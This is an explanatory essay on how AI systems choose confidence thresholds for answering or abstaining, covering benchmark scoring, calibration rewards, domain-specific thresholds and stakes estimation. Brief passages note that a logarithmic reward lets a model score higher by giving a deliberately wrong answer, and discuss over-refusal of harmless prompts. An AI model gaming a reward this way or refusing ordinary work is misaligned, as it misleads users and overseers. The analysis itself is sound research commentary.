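When a question comes without a rubric, whoever scores the answers decides how heavily to penalize a wrong one, often without thinking of it as a choice. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Nine gave "I don't know" no credit, the same as an error, which amounts to a threshold of zero. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies from 1 to 10. Under its guidelines, a reply that doesn't help the user may get 3 or 4, while a fair reply containing hallucinations may get 5 or 6. Abstaining can therefore score lower than being wrong, in which case the formula from the previous section gives a threshold below zero.

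Anthropic has reported a "net score" that subtracts a point for each error, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 0.5. Kalai and colleagues consider this better than a threshold of zero but not right for every context.

The exact penalty for a wrong answer hardly matters in some comparisons. Without a rubric, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and it abstained on the rest. o4-mini has higher accuracy, but if a correct answer earns 1 point, GPT-5-mini scores better once an error loses more than about 0.08 points. Two people who disagree about whether an error should lose 1 point or 9 could still both prefer GPT-5-mini.

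To set a threshold for one model, a developer needs a more definite view of the costs. The ranking mentioned earlier, which puts a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, comes from the 18 December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a document that sets out the company's intentions for its models. OpenAI's blog post about the preprint, also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, instead summarises the Spec as saying that it is better to indicate uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be incorrect. Taken literally, this would forbid a confident answer whenever the model's confidence is below 1, because the answer may be incorrect. Neither formulation helps a model decide whether to answer when its confidence is 0.72.

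The ranking doesn't measure how much worse an error is than silence. One way to find out is to ask the user, "How likely would an answer have to be right before you would rather hear it than nothing?" The reply is the threshold, so nobody has to quantify the harm of an error first. People often offer similar information unprompted. The visitor might say "a rough idea is fine" or "only tell me if you're certain, it's the last bus", and both remarks narrow the range of suitable thresholds a good deal, though neither contains a number.

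The person asking is usually the best judge of how much an error would harm them, but it may harm other people too. A building manager in a hurry might accept a guess about the elevator's capacity limit, whereas the passengers would want a much higher confidence threshold. A company that runs a chatbot also has its own interests, since users may leave if it keeps saying "I don't know", while a wrong answer may harm someone who never complains. People can therefore disagree about whose interests should count, which is another way the threshold depends on values.

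### Rudner and Jeffrey on accepting a hypothesis

Philosophers of science had a similar dispute in the 1950s. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot leave ethics to other people. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

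Accepting a hypothesis is much like giving a plain answer, and judging the evidence "strong enough" means applying a threshold. If Rudner is right, a developer cannot build a system that gives plain answers without assuming something about how serious mistakes are. The developer can only choose that assumption openly or let it follow from some other decision.

Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists can assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them, and leave the decisions to the people who must act. He pointed out that the same hypothesis can matter to several decisions with different stakes. Someone who plans to give a batch of polio vaccine to children, for example, should require more certainty that it contains no live virus than someone who plans to give it to animals. If the scientist reports a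 probability instead of simply accepting the hypothesis, each of them can apply their own standard.

This is also an argument against a fixed threshold for a chatbot. In the earlier example, the visitor should rely on an answer only if the confidence is above 0.97 when the timetable is across the square, but anything above 0.67 is enough when it is across town. The resident can say "I'm 72% sure that it's 11.40" without knowing where the timetable is, and the visitor can use that answer in either case.

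Rudner had anticipated this objection in his original paper. He argued that a scientist who determines that a hypothesis has a probability of 0.72 has accepted another hypothesis, that its probability is 0.72. The scientist must have decided that the evidence for this second hypothesis was strong enough, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey did not agree that assigning a probability to a hypothesis means accepting a further hypothesis about it.

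### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

Rudner's answer applies in practice to AI systems. Suppose a system estimates its confidence by answering the question about the bus 25 times and counting how often it gets the same result. It gets "11.40" 18 times and reports 72%. That figure has a standard error of about nine percentage points, even as an estimate of how often the system would answer "11.40" in the long run. Using 2,500 attempts would reduce the standard error to about one point but would take a hundred times as much computation. Whoever decided that 25 attempts were enough was judging how much an inaccurate figure matters, which is the kind of judgement Rudner meant.

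Choosing 25 is a much smaller judgement than setting a threshold, though. Suppose the true probability is 0.65 and the system reports 0.72. The error changes the decision only for people whose thresholds lie between the two figures. If the timetable is across the square, the visitor walks over to it either way. If it is across town, he relies on the answer when he shouldn't, but his expected loss is 35% of £60, or £21, and he counts the walk as a £20 loss, so the error costs him £1 on average. Rudner is right that values come into the choice of 25, but they matter far less than they would if the system had to choose between "11.40" and silence on the visitor's behalf.

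A more serious problem is that a system has to decide which answers are worth reporting. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of a chatbot that says it is "1/365 certain" that someone's birthday is 7 March. The figure may be accurate, but users don't want to hear it. In the journal article, Kalai and colleagues describe an extreme case, a model that has zero calibration error because it always answers wrongly and always reports 0% confidence. They think it would be better in many applications to withhold such answers, particularly from users who ignore low-confidence warnings. A system that withholds them has a threshold again, even if it is a low one. Jeffrey's scientist has a similar problem, because a report that listed every conceivable hypothesis with its probability would be too long to read.

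Reporting confidence also assumes that there is somebody to report to. Suppose an assistant clearing space on its user's computer is 98% sure that a folder contains only temporary files, and it can either delete the folder or ask first. Asking would take one minute of the user's time, and deleting the wrong folder would lose her a working day of 480 minutes. The expected loss from deleting is 2% of 480, or 9.6 minutes, so the assistant should ask. By the threshold formula, it should delete without asking only if its confidence is above (−1 + 480)/480, or about 0.998.

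If the user is asleep and the disk is about to fill up, the assistant can't ask her, and doing nothing would also do harm. The assistant could write "98%" in a log, but it would still have to either delete the folder or leave it. Jeffrey's proposal doesn't help here and wasn't meant to, because it leaves decisions to whoever has to act, which in this case is the assistant. To decide, the assistant needs to know how bad each mistake would be, either from the user or the developer or from its own estimate of what the user would want. Rudner and Jeffrey would presumably agree on this, since their dispute was about whether a scientist *as such* has to make decisions of this kind.

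### A reward that covers every threshold

If a system is to report its confidence, someone has to train it to report accurately. Developers often improve a model's reasoning by reinforcement learning, in which its outputs earn rewards and the training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q along with its answer and used the reward

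y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a long-established measure of the accuracy of forecasts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) works out the two cases. A correct answer earns 1 − (q − 1)² and a wrong one earns −q². With a stated confidence of 0.72, that is about 0.92 for a correct answer and −0.52 for a wrong one.

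The reward contains no threshold, but it is equivalent to a sum over all thresholds. For a user with threshold t, a correct answer scores 1 − t, a wrong answer −t and an abstention 0. These are the scores from the second version of the open rubric with t subtracted from each, so they lead to the same decisions. Giving an answer earns y − t, where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

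If users' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a system with confidence q answers the users whose thresholds are below q and abstains for the rest. Its total score is the integral of y − t from t = 0 to t = q, which is qy − q²/2. Twice this is 2qy − q².

Expanding the reward gives the same expression. First, y − (q − y)² = y − q² + 2qy − y². Because y is either 0 or 1, y² equals y, and those two terms cancel. Therefore

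y − (q − y)² = 2qy − q² = 2 ∫₀^q (y − t) dt.

The same expression shows why the reward encourages honesty. If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward is 2pq − q², which equals p² − (q − p)². The model does best by stating q = p, because any other value lowers the expected reward by (q − p)². At q = p, the expected reward is p², so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be correct. Damani and colleagues prove both properties.

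The second property depends on the choice of penalty. With a logarithmic penalty, stating its true confidence still gives a model the best expected score for any given answer, but the model can sometimes score higher by choosing a worse answer. Suppose a logarithmic penalty, using natural logarithms, replaces the squared term. A model that has a 50% chance of being right and states that confidence has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It would score exactly 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Under the Brier version, the honest answer has an expected score of 0.25, so the deliberately wrong answer would score lower.

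Damani and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so the model would often lack the information it needed. They compared the trained model with the original and with a copy trained on the usual reward. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The last two columns are averages over six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

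| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The model trained on the usual reward was wrong 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, which is what a model would get by assigning 100% confidence to every answer. A separate model trained only to evaluate the first one's answers reduced this error to 0.07, but required running two large models instead of one. When the researchers trained on mathematics problems instead, the new reward reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10.

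A model can be well calibrated without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that reported 62% confidence for every question on HotpotQA would be almost perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score would be about 0.24. The trained model scored 0.21, only a little better. Given one correct and one incorrect answer at random, it assigned the higher confidence to the correct one about 69% of the time, where chance would give 50%. On the six other datasets, its stated confidence was off by 21 percentage points on average. A user who asks for answers with confidence above 0.75 may therefore get many whose real chance of being right is far lower.

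This training required no choice of threshold, since each user can compare q with their own t afterwards. Spreading the imagined users evenly from 0 to 1 was still a choice. In principle it makes no difference, because stating q = p is best for every user, so any weighting that gives some weight to every threshold leads to the same ideal model. In practice models are imperfect, and the weighting determines which inaccuracies the training penalizes most.

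Suppose a model makes two kinds of mistake equally often. On some questions its confidence is 0.2 when its chance of being right is 0.4, and on others its confidence is 0.98 when the chance is 0.90. The first mistake loses 0.04 in expected reward and the second loses 0.0064, so correcting the first raises the reward about six times as much. But a hospital with a threshold of 0.95 would benefit only from correcting the second. The model abstains at both 0.2 and 0.4, so the first mistake doesn't affect the hospital. The second makes the model answer when it should abstain, and with the matching penalty of 19 for a wrong answer, each of those answers loses a point on average. A developer training a model for hospitals would therefore have good reason to give more weight to thresholds above 0.9, but that wouldn't help in a pub quiz that deducts nothing for wrong answers.

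## Sorting questions into domains

A chatbot that uses different thresholds for different domains usually applies them in four steps, shown here with the earlier thresholds of 0.9 for health and 0.3 for trivia.

1. A question arrives: "Is ibuprofen safe with this blood-pressure tablet?"
2. The domain classifier assigns it to health.
3. The system looks up the threshold for health, which is 0.9.
4. The system compares its confidence of 0.55 with 0.9 and abstains.

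If the classifier had assigned the question to trivia in step 2, the system would have given its wrong answer. Steps 3 and 4 would not have caught the mistake, because they depend on that label.

### An adaptive abstention system

Sharma, Tapas and Patra (2026), in *Improving LLM Reliability Through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection*, describe a more elaborate version. Their system infers a domain for each prompt and also uses a trust score for the user. A language model drafts a reply, and five detectors then produce scores. The detectors cover unsafe content, the model's confidence in its draft, questions beyond the model's knowledge, whether the tone suits the domain, and repetition of earlier replies. The first four have thresholds that vary according to the formula

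threshold = base + α × sensitivity(domain) − β × trust(user),

where α and β set the weight of each adjustment. The domain adjustments are +0.15 for medicine, +0.12 for finance, +0.05 for education, −0.05 for casual conversation and −0.10 for creative writing. The table applies two of them and leaves out trust. Sharma and colleagues work out only the safety row themselves.

| Detector | Base | Medicine | Creative writing |
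|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Confidence | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Knowledge boundary | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Context | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The system abstains if any of these four scores is below its threshold, or if the repetition score is above 0.9.

The adjustments aren't based on how bad errors are, and they would be hard to justify that way. If the scores were probabilities, adding 0.15 for medicine would multiply the error penalty by almost five (from 4 to 19) for a detector with a threshold of 0.80, but only by two (from 1.5 to 3) for one with a threshold of 0.60. A designer who thinks medical errors are five times as bad as others should multiply the penalty by five and calculate the threshold from that.

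The confidence score is a weighted sum of perplexity, entropy and variance, not a probability. Perplexity and entropy rise as a model becomes less certain, but the published rule abstains on low scores, so the system would tend to withhold the answers it was most certain of. The code presumably reverses the score, but the paper doesn't include this step.

Lowering the threshold for trusted users also makes more sense if the threshold is meant to prevent misuse than if it is meant to prevent errors, because a wrong dose harms a trustworthy patient as much as anyone else.

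To test the adjustments, Sharma and colleagues compared the system with a static version that used a threshold of 0.6 for every detector, on prompts labelled by domain. The adjusted system refused 3 harmless prompts, while the static version refused 15. Precision, the share of refusals that were justified, rose from 0.75 to 0.95, and recall, the share of unsafe prompts refused, rose from 0.80 to 0.98. These figures imply that the test contained only about 56 unsafe prompts. The share of harmless prompts refused fell from 25% to 3% in creative writing and from 15% to 2% in medicine.

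The result for medicine is odd because all four medical thresholds in the table are above 0.6, and raising a threshold can only add refusals under the published rule. The improvement must have come from something else. It may have come from the repetition detector, which refused any reply with a similarity score above 0.6 in the static version but only those above 0.9 in the adaptive one. Or the trust term may have lowered some thresholds. A static version with the same base values would have let readers see what the domain adjustments contributed.

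The test also counted refusals of unsafe prompts rather than wrong answers to ordinary questions, and the paper does not report how accurately the system infers the domain. The paper is a useful description of how to build such a system, but weak evidence that sorting questions by domain prevents errors.

### Different stakes or different calibration

Sharma and colleagues set a higher threshold for medicine because mistakes there are riskier. A designer might also want separate thresholds because the system's confidence is more reliable in some domains than in others. Suppose an error loses 3 points in every domain, so the system should answer when its chance of being right is above 0.75. In geography, answers with a confidence of 0.75 are right 75% of the time. In local history the system is overconfident, and answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right only 75% of the time. The system therefore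 needs a threshold of 0.75 for geography and 0.9 for local history, even though the stakes are the same.

The separate thresholds for crops in the farmland images served the same purpose. *Knowing When Not to Answer* by Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), which shares its main title with the earlier paper on scientific claims, gives an example that uses a chatbot's stated confidence. They built two sets of questions, 553 about images from science and medicine and 1,526 about long documents. They made nearly half of the questions unanswerable, for example by masking part of an image or removing a page. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered and rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated any answer rated at or below a cut-off as an abstention.

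They judged each cut-off by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect decisions and about 0 for decisions no better than chance.

| Question set | Best cut-off | Correlation | Unanswerable questions on which the system abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 1 | 0.113 | 5.5% |
| Documents | 4 | 0.368 | 76.6% |

The same measure applied to both sets, so the difference between the cut-offs has nothing to do with stakes. A separate threshold for each domain would not necessarily solve the problem, though. On the image questions, the model reported high confidence whether or not a question had an answer, and even the best cut-off did little better than chance. A separate threshold can correct for confidence that is uniformly too high but can't help much when confidence is about the same for right and wrong answers. Madhusudhan and colleagues also chose these cut-offs on the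 same questions they used to score them, so the correlations are upper bounds.

A classifier that sorts questions by subject may not separate those that need different calibration. Moon calibrated the confidence of small open models on TriviaQA and applied the result to PopQA, another set of short factual questions, sampled evenly from well-known to obscure subjects. With a threshold of 0.75, the models answered 29% of the PopQA questions and scored worse than if they had abstained on all of them. Calibrating on PopQA and applying the result to TriviaQA made the models too cautious. Most domain classifiers would put both sets under "trivia", and the stakes are equally low in both.

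The design therefore benefits from keeping the two reasons separate. One component can convert raw confidence into a probability, using different conversions for different groups of questions where needed, and another can supply the error penalty. If a developer switches to a better calibrated model, the conversion has to change but the penalty doesn't. If the system stores only a threshold of 0.9 for health questions, the developer can't tell whether the new model needs a lower one.

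The separation also matters for the argument that domains are arbitrary, because a developer can choose domains without judging how bad an error is. The developer can test whether geography and local history need different conversions by checking whether separate conversions predict accuracy better on new questions. The number of groups is a compromise, since dividing 1,000 test questions among 20 groups leaves only 50 for each. An observed accuracy of 75% then has a standard error of about six percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for the whole set.

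### When the domain is uncertain

Suppose medical questions have an error penalty of 19 and trivia questions a penalty of 1, so their thresholds are 0.95 and 0.5. A classifier gives a question a 0.4 chance of being medical and a 0.6 chance of being trivia. If the system sorts the question into the more likely domain, it applies the trivia threshold.

The 0.4 chance that the question is medical then has no effect on the decision. To take it into account, the system can average the penalties:

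L = 0.4 × 19 + 0.6 × 1 = 8.2

t = 8.2 / 9.2 ≈ 0.89

This calculation assumes that a correct answer is worth the same in both domains and that the system's chance of being correct does not depend on the question's domain.

At a confidence of 0.7, sorting leads the system to answer. If the question is trivia, answering earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4 points on average. If it is medical, answering earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 19 = −5 points. The average of the two, weighted by the probability of each domain, is −1.76 points, so the system should abstain. Averaging the thresholds instead of the penalties would give a threshold of 0.68, which is still too low and would lead the system to answer.

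| Chance that the question is medical | Average penalty | Threshold from averaging | Threshold from sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 8.2 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 11.8 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Even a 10% chance that the question is medical raises the threshold to 0.74. The classifier's probabilities also need to be calibrated. If only 10% of the questions it rates as 40% likely to be medical actually are, the right threshold for them is 0.74, not 0.89.

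Changing either assumption changes the calculation. If a correct medical answer is worth 4 points and a correct trivia answer 1, the average value of a correct answer is 2.2. The threshold becomes 8.2 / (2.2 + 8.2), or about 0.79, because abstaining now gives up more points.

The chance of being correct can also depend on the domain, especially when a question means different things in each. Suppose the system is certain to be right if the question is trivia but has only a 0.8 chance if it is medical. Its overall chance of being correct is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, which is above 0.89. But every possible error is a medical one, so the expected score from answering is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.2 × 19) = −0.6. The system should abstain, and it has to calculate the expected score for each domain before averaging to determine this.

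With averaging, the system never has to decide whether the question is medical. It still needs an estimate of the stakes, here 8.2, but under the two simplifying assumptions, any other method that produced the same estimate would lead to the same decision.

### Estimating stakes without domains

Domains are a rough guide to stakes. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations with Claude, which a language model sorted into four tiers by stakes. Tier 0 was for private tasks that are easy to undo, and tier 3 was for tasks where an error would have severe consequences. The ratings reflected whether the user could reverse the result, who would see it and how much damage it could do.

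Legal and financial guidance had the highest average, 2.14, but only about 24% of those conversations were in the top tier. Personal health and lifestyle guidance averaged 1.19, below software development at 1.37. A strict threshold for everything under "health" would therefore withhold many answers about sleep and exercise, while a lenient one for software would still apply when someone is about to delete a company's database.

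These ratings are only approximate. To check each type of rating, the researchers compared the model's labels with their own on ten conversations and found 56% agreement. They revised the instructions until agreement reached 100%, but they tested the revisions on the same ten conversations, so the second figure is little evidence of how well the labels would agree on new ones. The ratings also measure how serious a task is, not how much worse a wrong answer would be than no answer.

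Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, estimated a separate penalty for each of 15,000 test questions. They showed language models four questions at a time and asked which would be the most harmful to answer wrongly, and which the least, if an ordinary adult relied on the answer. A statistical model combined these choices into a scale. The penalties range from 0.07 to about 105, with a median of 2. The penalty is 14.56 for a question about treating a patient's hand tremors, 4.77 for one about the legal definition of hearsay, and 1.07 for one about what two cocktails have in common.

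To check the scale, 25 postgraduate students made the same kind of comparison for 1,500 of the questions. The rank correlation between the students' scale and the models' was 0.71, where 1 would mean an identical order. Some of that agreement could come from domains, since both the students and the models might rank medical questions above cocktail questions. Lei and colleagues therefore shuffled the models' scores among questions from the same source 9,999 times, and the correlation never reached 0.71. So the models and the students also agreed to some extent on which questions within a source were more serious, although the test doesn't measure how closely.

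The comparisons determine only the ratios between penalties. They imply that a mistake about hearsay is about 4.5 times as bad as one about the cocktails, but not how either compares with the value of a correct answer. Lei and colleagues fixed that by setting the median penalty to 2, citing research on how people weigh losses against gains. They also subtract 2 points when a model refuses a question that has an answer. Their threshold is

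t = (L − 2) / (1 + L),

which is the general formula from earlier with a utility of −2 for abstaining. For hearsay, this gives (4.77 − 2) / 5.77, or 0.48. For the cocktails it is negative, so the system should always answer. If the median penalty were 4, the hearsay penalty would double and its threshold would rise to 0.72. The value judgement hasn't disappeared, but a designer can make it once for the whole scale instead of separately for each domain.

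It may also be possible to detect high stakes from the internal activity of the model that is answering. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B as it processed conversations. Probes reuse calculations the model has already done, so they need about a millionth as much computation as having a second language model read the conversation. One of the low-stakes training examples is a furious complaint about choosing a restaurant, which a classifier that relied on tone would wrongly label high-stakes.

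When the researchers allowed the best probe to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations by mistake, it caught 43% of the high-stakes ones. The best language model they compared it with caught 55%. They had removed conversations that GPT-4o rated from 4 to 7 on a ten-point scale of stakes, so the test covered only the clearer cases. A threshold rule also needs a penalty for the cases in the middle. The researchers also note that the probes are imperfectly calibrated, so a designer would have to adjust a score of 0.4 before using it in the averaging formula.

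The wording of a question may not show what the answer is for, as with the birthday question in a hospital. Suppose that 98% of the people who ask "How many millilitres are in a teaspoon?" are cooking and an error loses them 1 point, while 2% are measuring medicine for a child and an error loses 199 points. The average penalty is 4.96, and the confidence threshold is about 0.83. The penalty falls to 1 and the threshold to 0.5 if the user has already mentioned a cake, but they rise to 199 and 0.995 if she has mentioned a child with a fever. The system therefore has to estimate the penalty using earlier messages or what the operator has told it about its users. If neither helps, it can ask what the measurement is for.

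### Whether models act on the stakes

A model that can rank questions by their stakes won't necessarily become more cautious when the stakes are high. Lei and colleagues compared the results of Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol across subjects and found that each had a fairly stable tendency to answer or refuse, regardless of how serious errors would be. They also tested two extra instructions on four models. The first was to answer only if the model had enough information and was confident. The second was to assess the consequences of a wrong answer first, and to be helpful when they were minor and cautious when they were serious. The table gives each model's utility score, from 0 (worst possible result) to 1 (best).

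| Model | No extra instruction | Answer only if confident | Consider the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The instruction about consequences worked better than the other for only one model. Half of the test questions called for a refusal, so any instruction that made a model refuse more often could raise its score, even if the model had not weighed the stakes. Lei and colleagues suggest that models have trouble estimating how serious an error would be from a single question. That would fit with the models' better results when they compared four questions at once. A developer could therefore have a model compare each new question with a few whose penalties are already known.

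Another possible explanation is that models don't use the penalty even when they know it. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) stated the penalty in the prompt and found leading models "effectively penalty-blind". The results of Kalai and colleagues don't support a claim that strong, since their models usually abstained more at higher thresholds.

A developer can get around this by making the comparison outside the model. Moon did so with twelve versions of small open models, using ordinary code to compare each model's recalibrated confidence with the threshold. The average share of questions answered fell from 46% at a threshold of 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. The same models had barely responded to a threshold stated in their instructions. The code applies whatever penalty it receives, so an estimate of the stakes for each question could replace the fixed thresholds without changing the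 model.

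## Borderline questions and abrupt cut-offs

Suppose two visitors ask for the times of different buses. The system's threshold is 0.75, and its confidence is 0.76 for one bus and 0.74 for the other, so it gives the first visitor a time and tells the second "I don't know". Fairness normally requires treating like cases alike, so the second visitor seems to have reason to complain.

He has lost very little, though. If a user with threshold t scores a correct answer as 1 − t, a wrong one as −t and an abstention as 0, an answer given at confidence p has an expected score of p − t. The first visitor's answer has an expected score 0.01 points higher than abstaining, and an answer to the second visitor would have had one 0.01 points lower. The system switches abruptly between abstaining and answering at the threshold, but the expected benefit of answering changes gradually and is zero at that point.

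### What a misplaced threshold costs

Suppose the right threshold is t and a designer uses a higher one, t′. The system then withholds every answer with a confidence between t and t′, and each would have earned p − t on average. Let f be the density of confidence, so that f(p)dp is the share of questions with a confidence in a small interval dp around p. The loss per question is

∫ₜ^t′ (p − t) f(p) dp ≈ f(t)(t′ − t)²/2.

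The approximation holds if f changes little between the two thresholds. A threshold that is too low by the same distance causes the same loss, because the system then gives answers that each lose t − p. Since the distance is squared, halving it divides the loss by four.

If confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, f is 1 everywhere. Using a threshold of 0.80 instead of 0.75 then loses 0.05²/2, or 0.00125 points per question. In exam scoring with an error penalty of 3, a correct answer earns 1 point instead of 0.25, so every figure is four times as large. The table uses exam scoring.

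| Threshold used | Expected points per 1,000 questions | Loss compared with 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1,000 | 1,125 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 125 |
| 0.75 | 125 | 0 |
| 0.76 | 124.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.80 | 120 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 80 | 45 |
| 1 | 0 | 125 |

Choosing a threshold of 0.75 rather than 0.76 changes the score by only 0.2 points in 125. If the abrupt cut-off itself is the problem, the probability of answering can rise evenly from 0 at a confidence of 0.70 to 1 at 0.80. This lowers the score by about 1.7 points per 1,000 questions.

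These losses are small only if the system's confidence is calibrated and the assumed penalty for errors is correct. If an error loses 19 points but the designer thinks it loses 3, the system uses a threshold of 0.75 and scores −375 points per 1,000 questions, whereas a threshold of 0.95 would have scored 25. If the system is overconfident, so that a stated confidence of 0.75 means a real chance of 0.60, it loses 45 points even with the same threshold.

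The effect of moving a threshold also depends on how many questions have confidence values near it. Some systems produce only a few distinct values, like the chatbot that rated its answers from 1 to 5. If 300 of 1,000 questions had a confidence of 0.78, moving the threshold from 0.75 to 0.80 would withhold all 300 answers and lose 36 points.

### Where "medical" begins

"Is it safe to eat cooked rice that has been in the fridge for n hours?" is a kitchen question when n is 1. One extra hour surely can't turn a kitchen question into a medical one, so it is still a kitchen question when n is 2, and by repeating the step, when n is 240. But a question about eating ten-day-old rice is about food poisoning, which is a medical matter. Starting from there and removing one hour at a time makes the question medical even when n is 1.

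This is a sorites argument, named after the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* traces such "little-by-little" arguments to the unclear limits of words like "heap". It uses baldness to show that they come in pairs. If removing one hair never makes a man bald, then a man with a single hair is not bald. A matching argument that adds hairs one by one leads to the conclusion that a man with a full head of hair is bald.

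Better labelling would not find the border. Raffman and Hyde (2025), in *Notes to Sorites Paradox*, say that people judging ages in pairs call someone aged 23,725 days (65 years) "old" when comparing that age with one a day greater, but "middle-aged" when comparing it with one a day less. People who label questions to train a domain classifier may well do the same with questions about rice, in which case the label of a borderline question would depend partly on which question they had just seen.

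The claim that domains are arbitrary makes what Asgeirsson, in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, calls a demonstrative use of the sorites. It uses the paradox to show that a word has borderline cases, then concludes from this that no principled rule can exist. That doesn't follow, because the rule needs an error penalty, and "medical" is only a stand-in for one.

Suppose the penalty rises in equal steps from 1 at one hour to 9 at 240 hours, and the system's confidence is always 0.8. Answering is worthwhile while the penalty is below 4, so the system answers up to 90 hours and abstains from 91. This switch is as abrupt as one at a domain border, but it doesn't require anyone to claim that the question becomes medical at 91 hours. Answering is worth about 0.004 points at 90 hours and −0.003 at 91.

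"Harm" is also a vague word, and no fact makes the penalty 4 rather than 4.1. Perhaps anyone can defend only a range from 3 to 5, which gives thresholds from 0.75 to 0.83. A designer who picks 4 uses a threshold of 0.80. If confidence is evenly spread, that choice loses 4% of the attainable score whether the right penalty was 3 or 5.

Vagueness lowers the score much more when domains are coarse. If the right threshold for the rice question is 0.6, a system with only two thresholds, 0.3 for cookery and 0.9 for health, is off by 0.3 whichever label it chooses. Over many questions like this one, with confidence spread evenly, it would lose 56% of the attainable score. The objection is therefore a good reason to use graded penalties.

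Some rules do need a boundary. If a company's licence forbids medical advice, its chatbot has to refuse medical questions however confident it is. Someone must then decide what counts as "medical", much as lawmakers set the age of adulthood, and justify that choice on grounds such as predictability.

### Whether uncertainty needs a threshold of its own

If a classifier gives a question a 0.4 chance of being medical, deciding whether to treat it as medical seems to require a second threshold, for the classifier. If the 0.4 is itself unreliable, deciding when to trust it seems to require a third threshold, and so on. Each new threshold would need justification as much as the first did.

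Averaging the penalties, as in the previous section, stops this regress at its first step, because the system uses 0.4 only as a weight. Doubt about the weight doesn't change the average. Suppose the right figure is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6. With penalties of 19 and 1, the average penalty is 4.6 in the first case and 11.8 in the second. The average of those is 8.2, the same as 0.4 gives. Further layers of doubt make no difference either, because the average penalty is linear in the probability. The only cut-off left is between answering and abstaining.

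The spread of the estimates can still matter if the system can find out more, but deciding whether to do so is also a comparison of expected utilities. That decision takes time too, and one could ask whether taking that time is worthwhile. Designers end this regress by fixing a computing budget in advance, which is sensible but does not answer the question in principle.

Uncertainty about values is harder. Suppose a designer knows all the facts about harm but can't decide whether an error should lose 3 points or 19, because she is unsure how much one person's disaster should weigh against many people's convenience. If she gives both views equal weight, the average penalty is 11 points and the threshold is 0.92.

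However, rescaling a view's utilities doesn't change that view's threshold. If she divides the second view's utilities by 19, a correct answer is worth 1/19 and an error −1. The average of the two views is then about 0.53 for a correct answer and −2 for an error, which gives a threshold of 0.79. If she instead rescales both views so that the difference in utility between a correct answer and an error is the same in each, the threshold is 0.85, halfway between 0.75 and 0.95.

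Neither view determines the scale. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty call this the problem of intertheoretic comparison. The designer could average over the methods of scaling, but that average would need a scale too, which restarts the regress.

It does limited damage because every such average lies between 0.75 and 0.95, and outside that range the two views agree. Of the ten invented questions, they disagree only about *Middlemarch*, the old bridge, and tin and lead. For those three, someone has to choose without a further rule.

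### Which class a question belongs to

The calculations so far assume that each question has a probability p of getting a correct answer. Suppose tests show that a system is right on 90% of transport questions and 60% of questions about small towns, but nobody has tested it on small-town buses. With a threshold of 0.75, the system should answer the visitor if the 90% figure applies and abstain if the 60% figure does.

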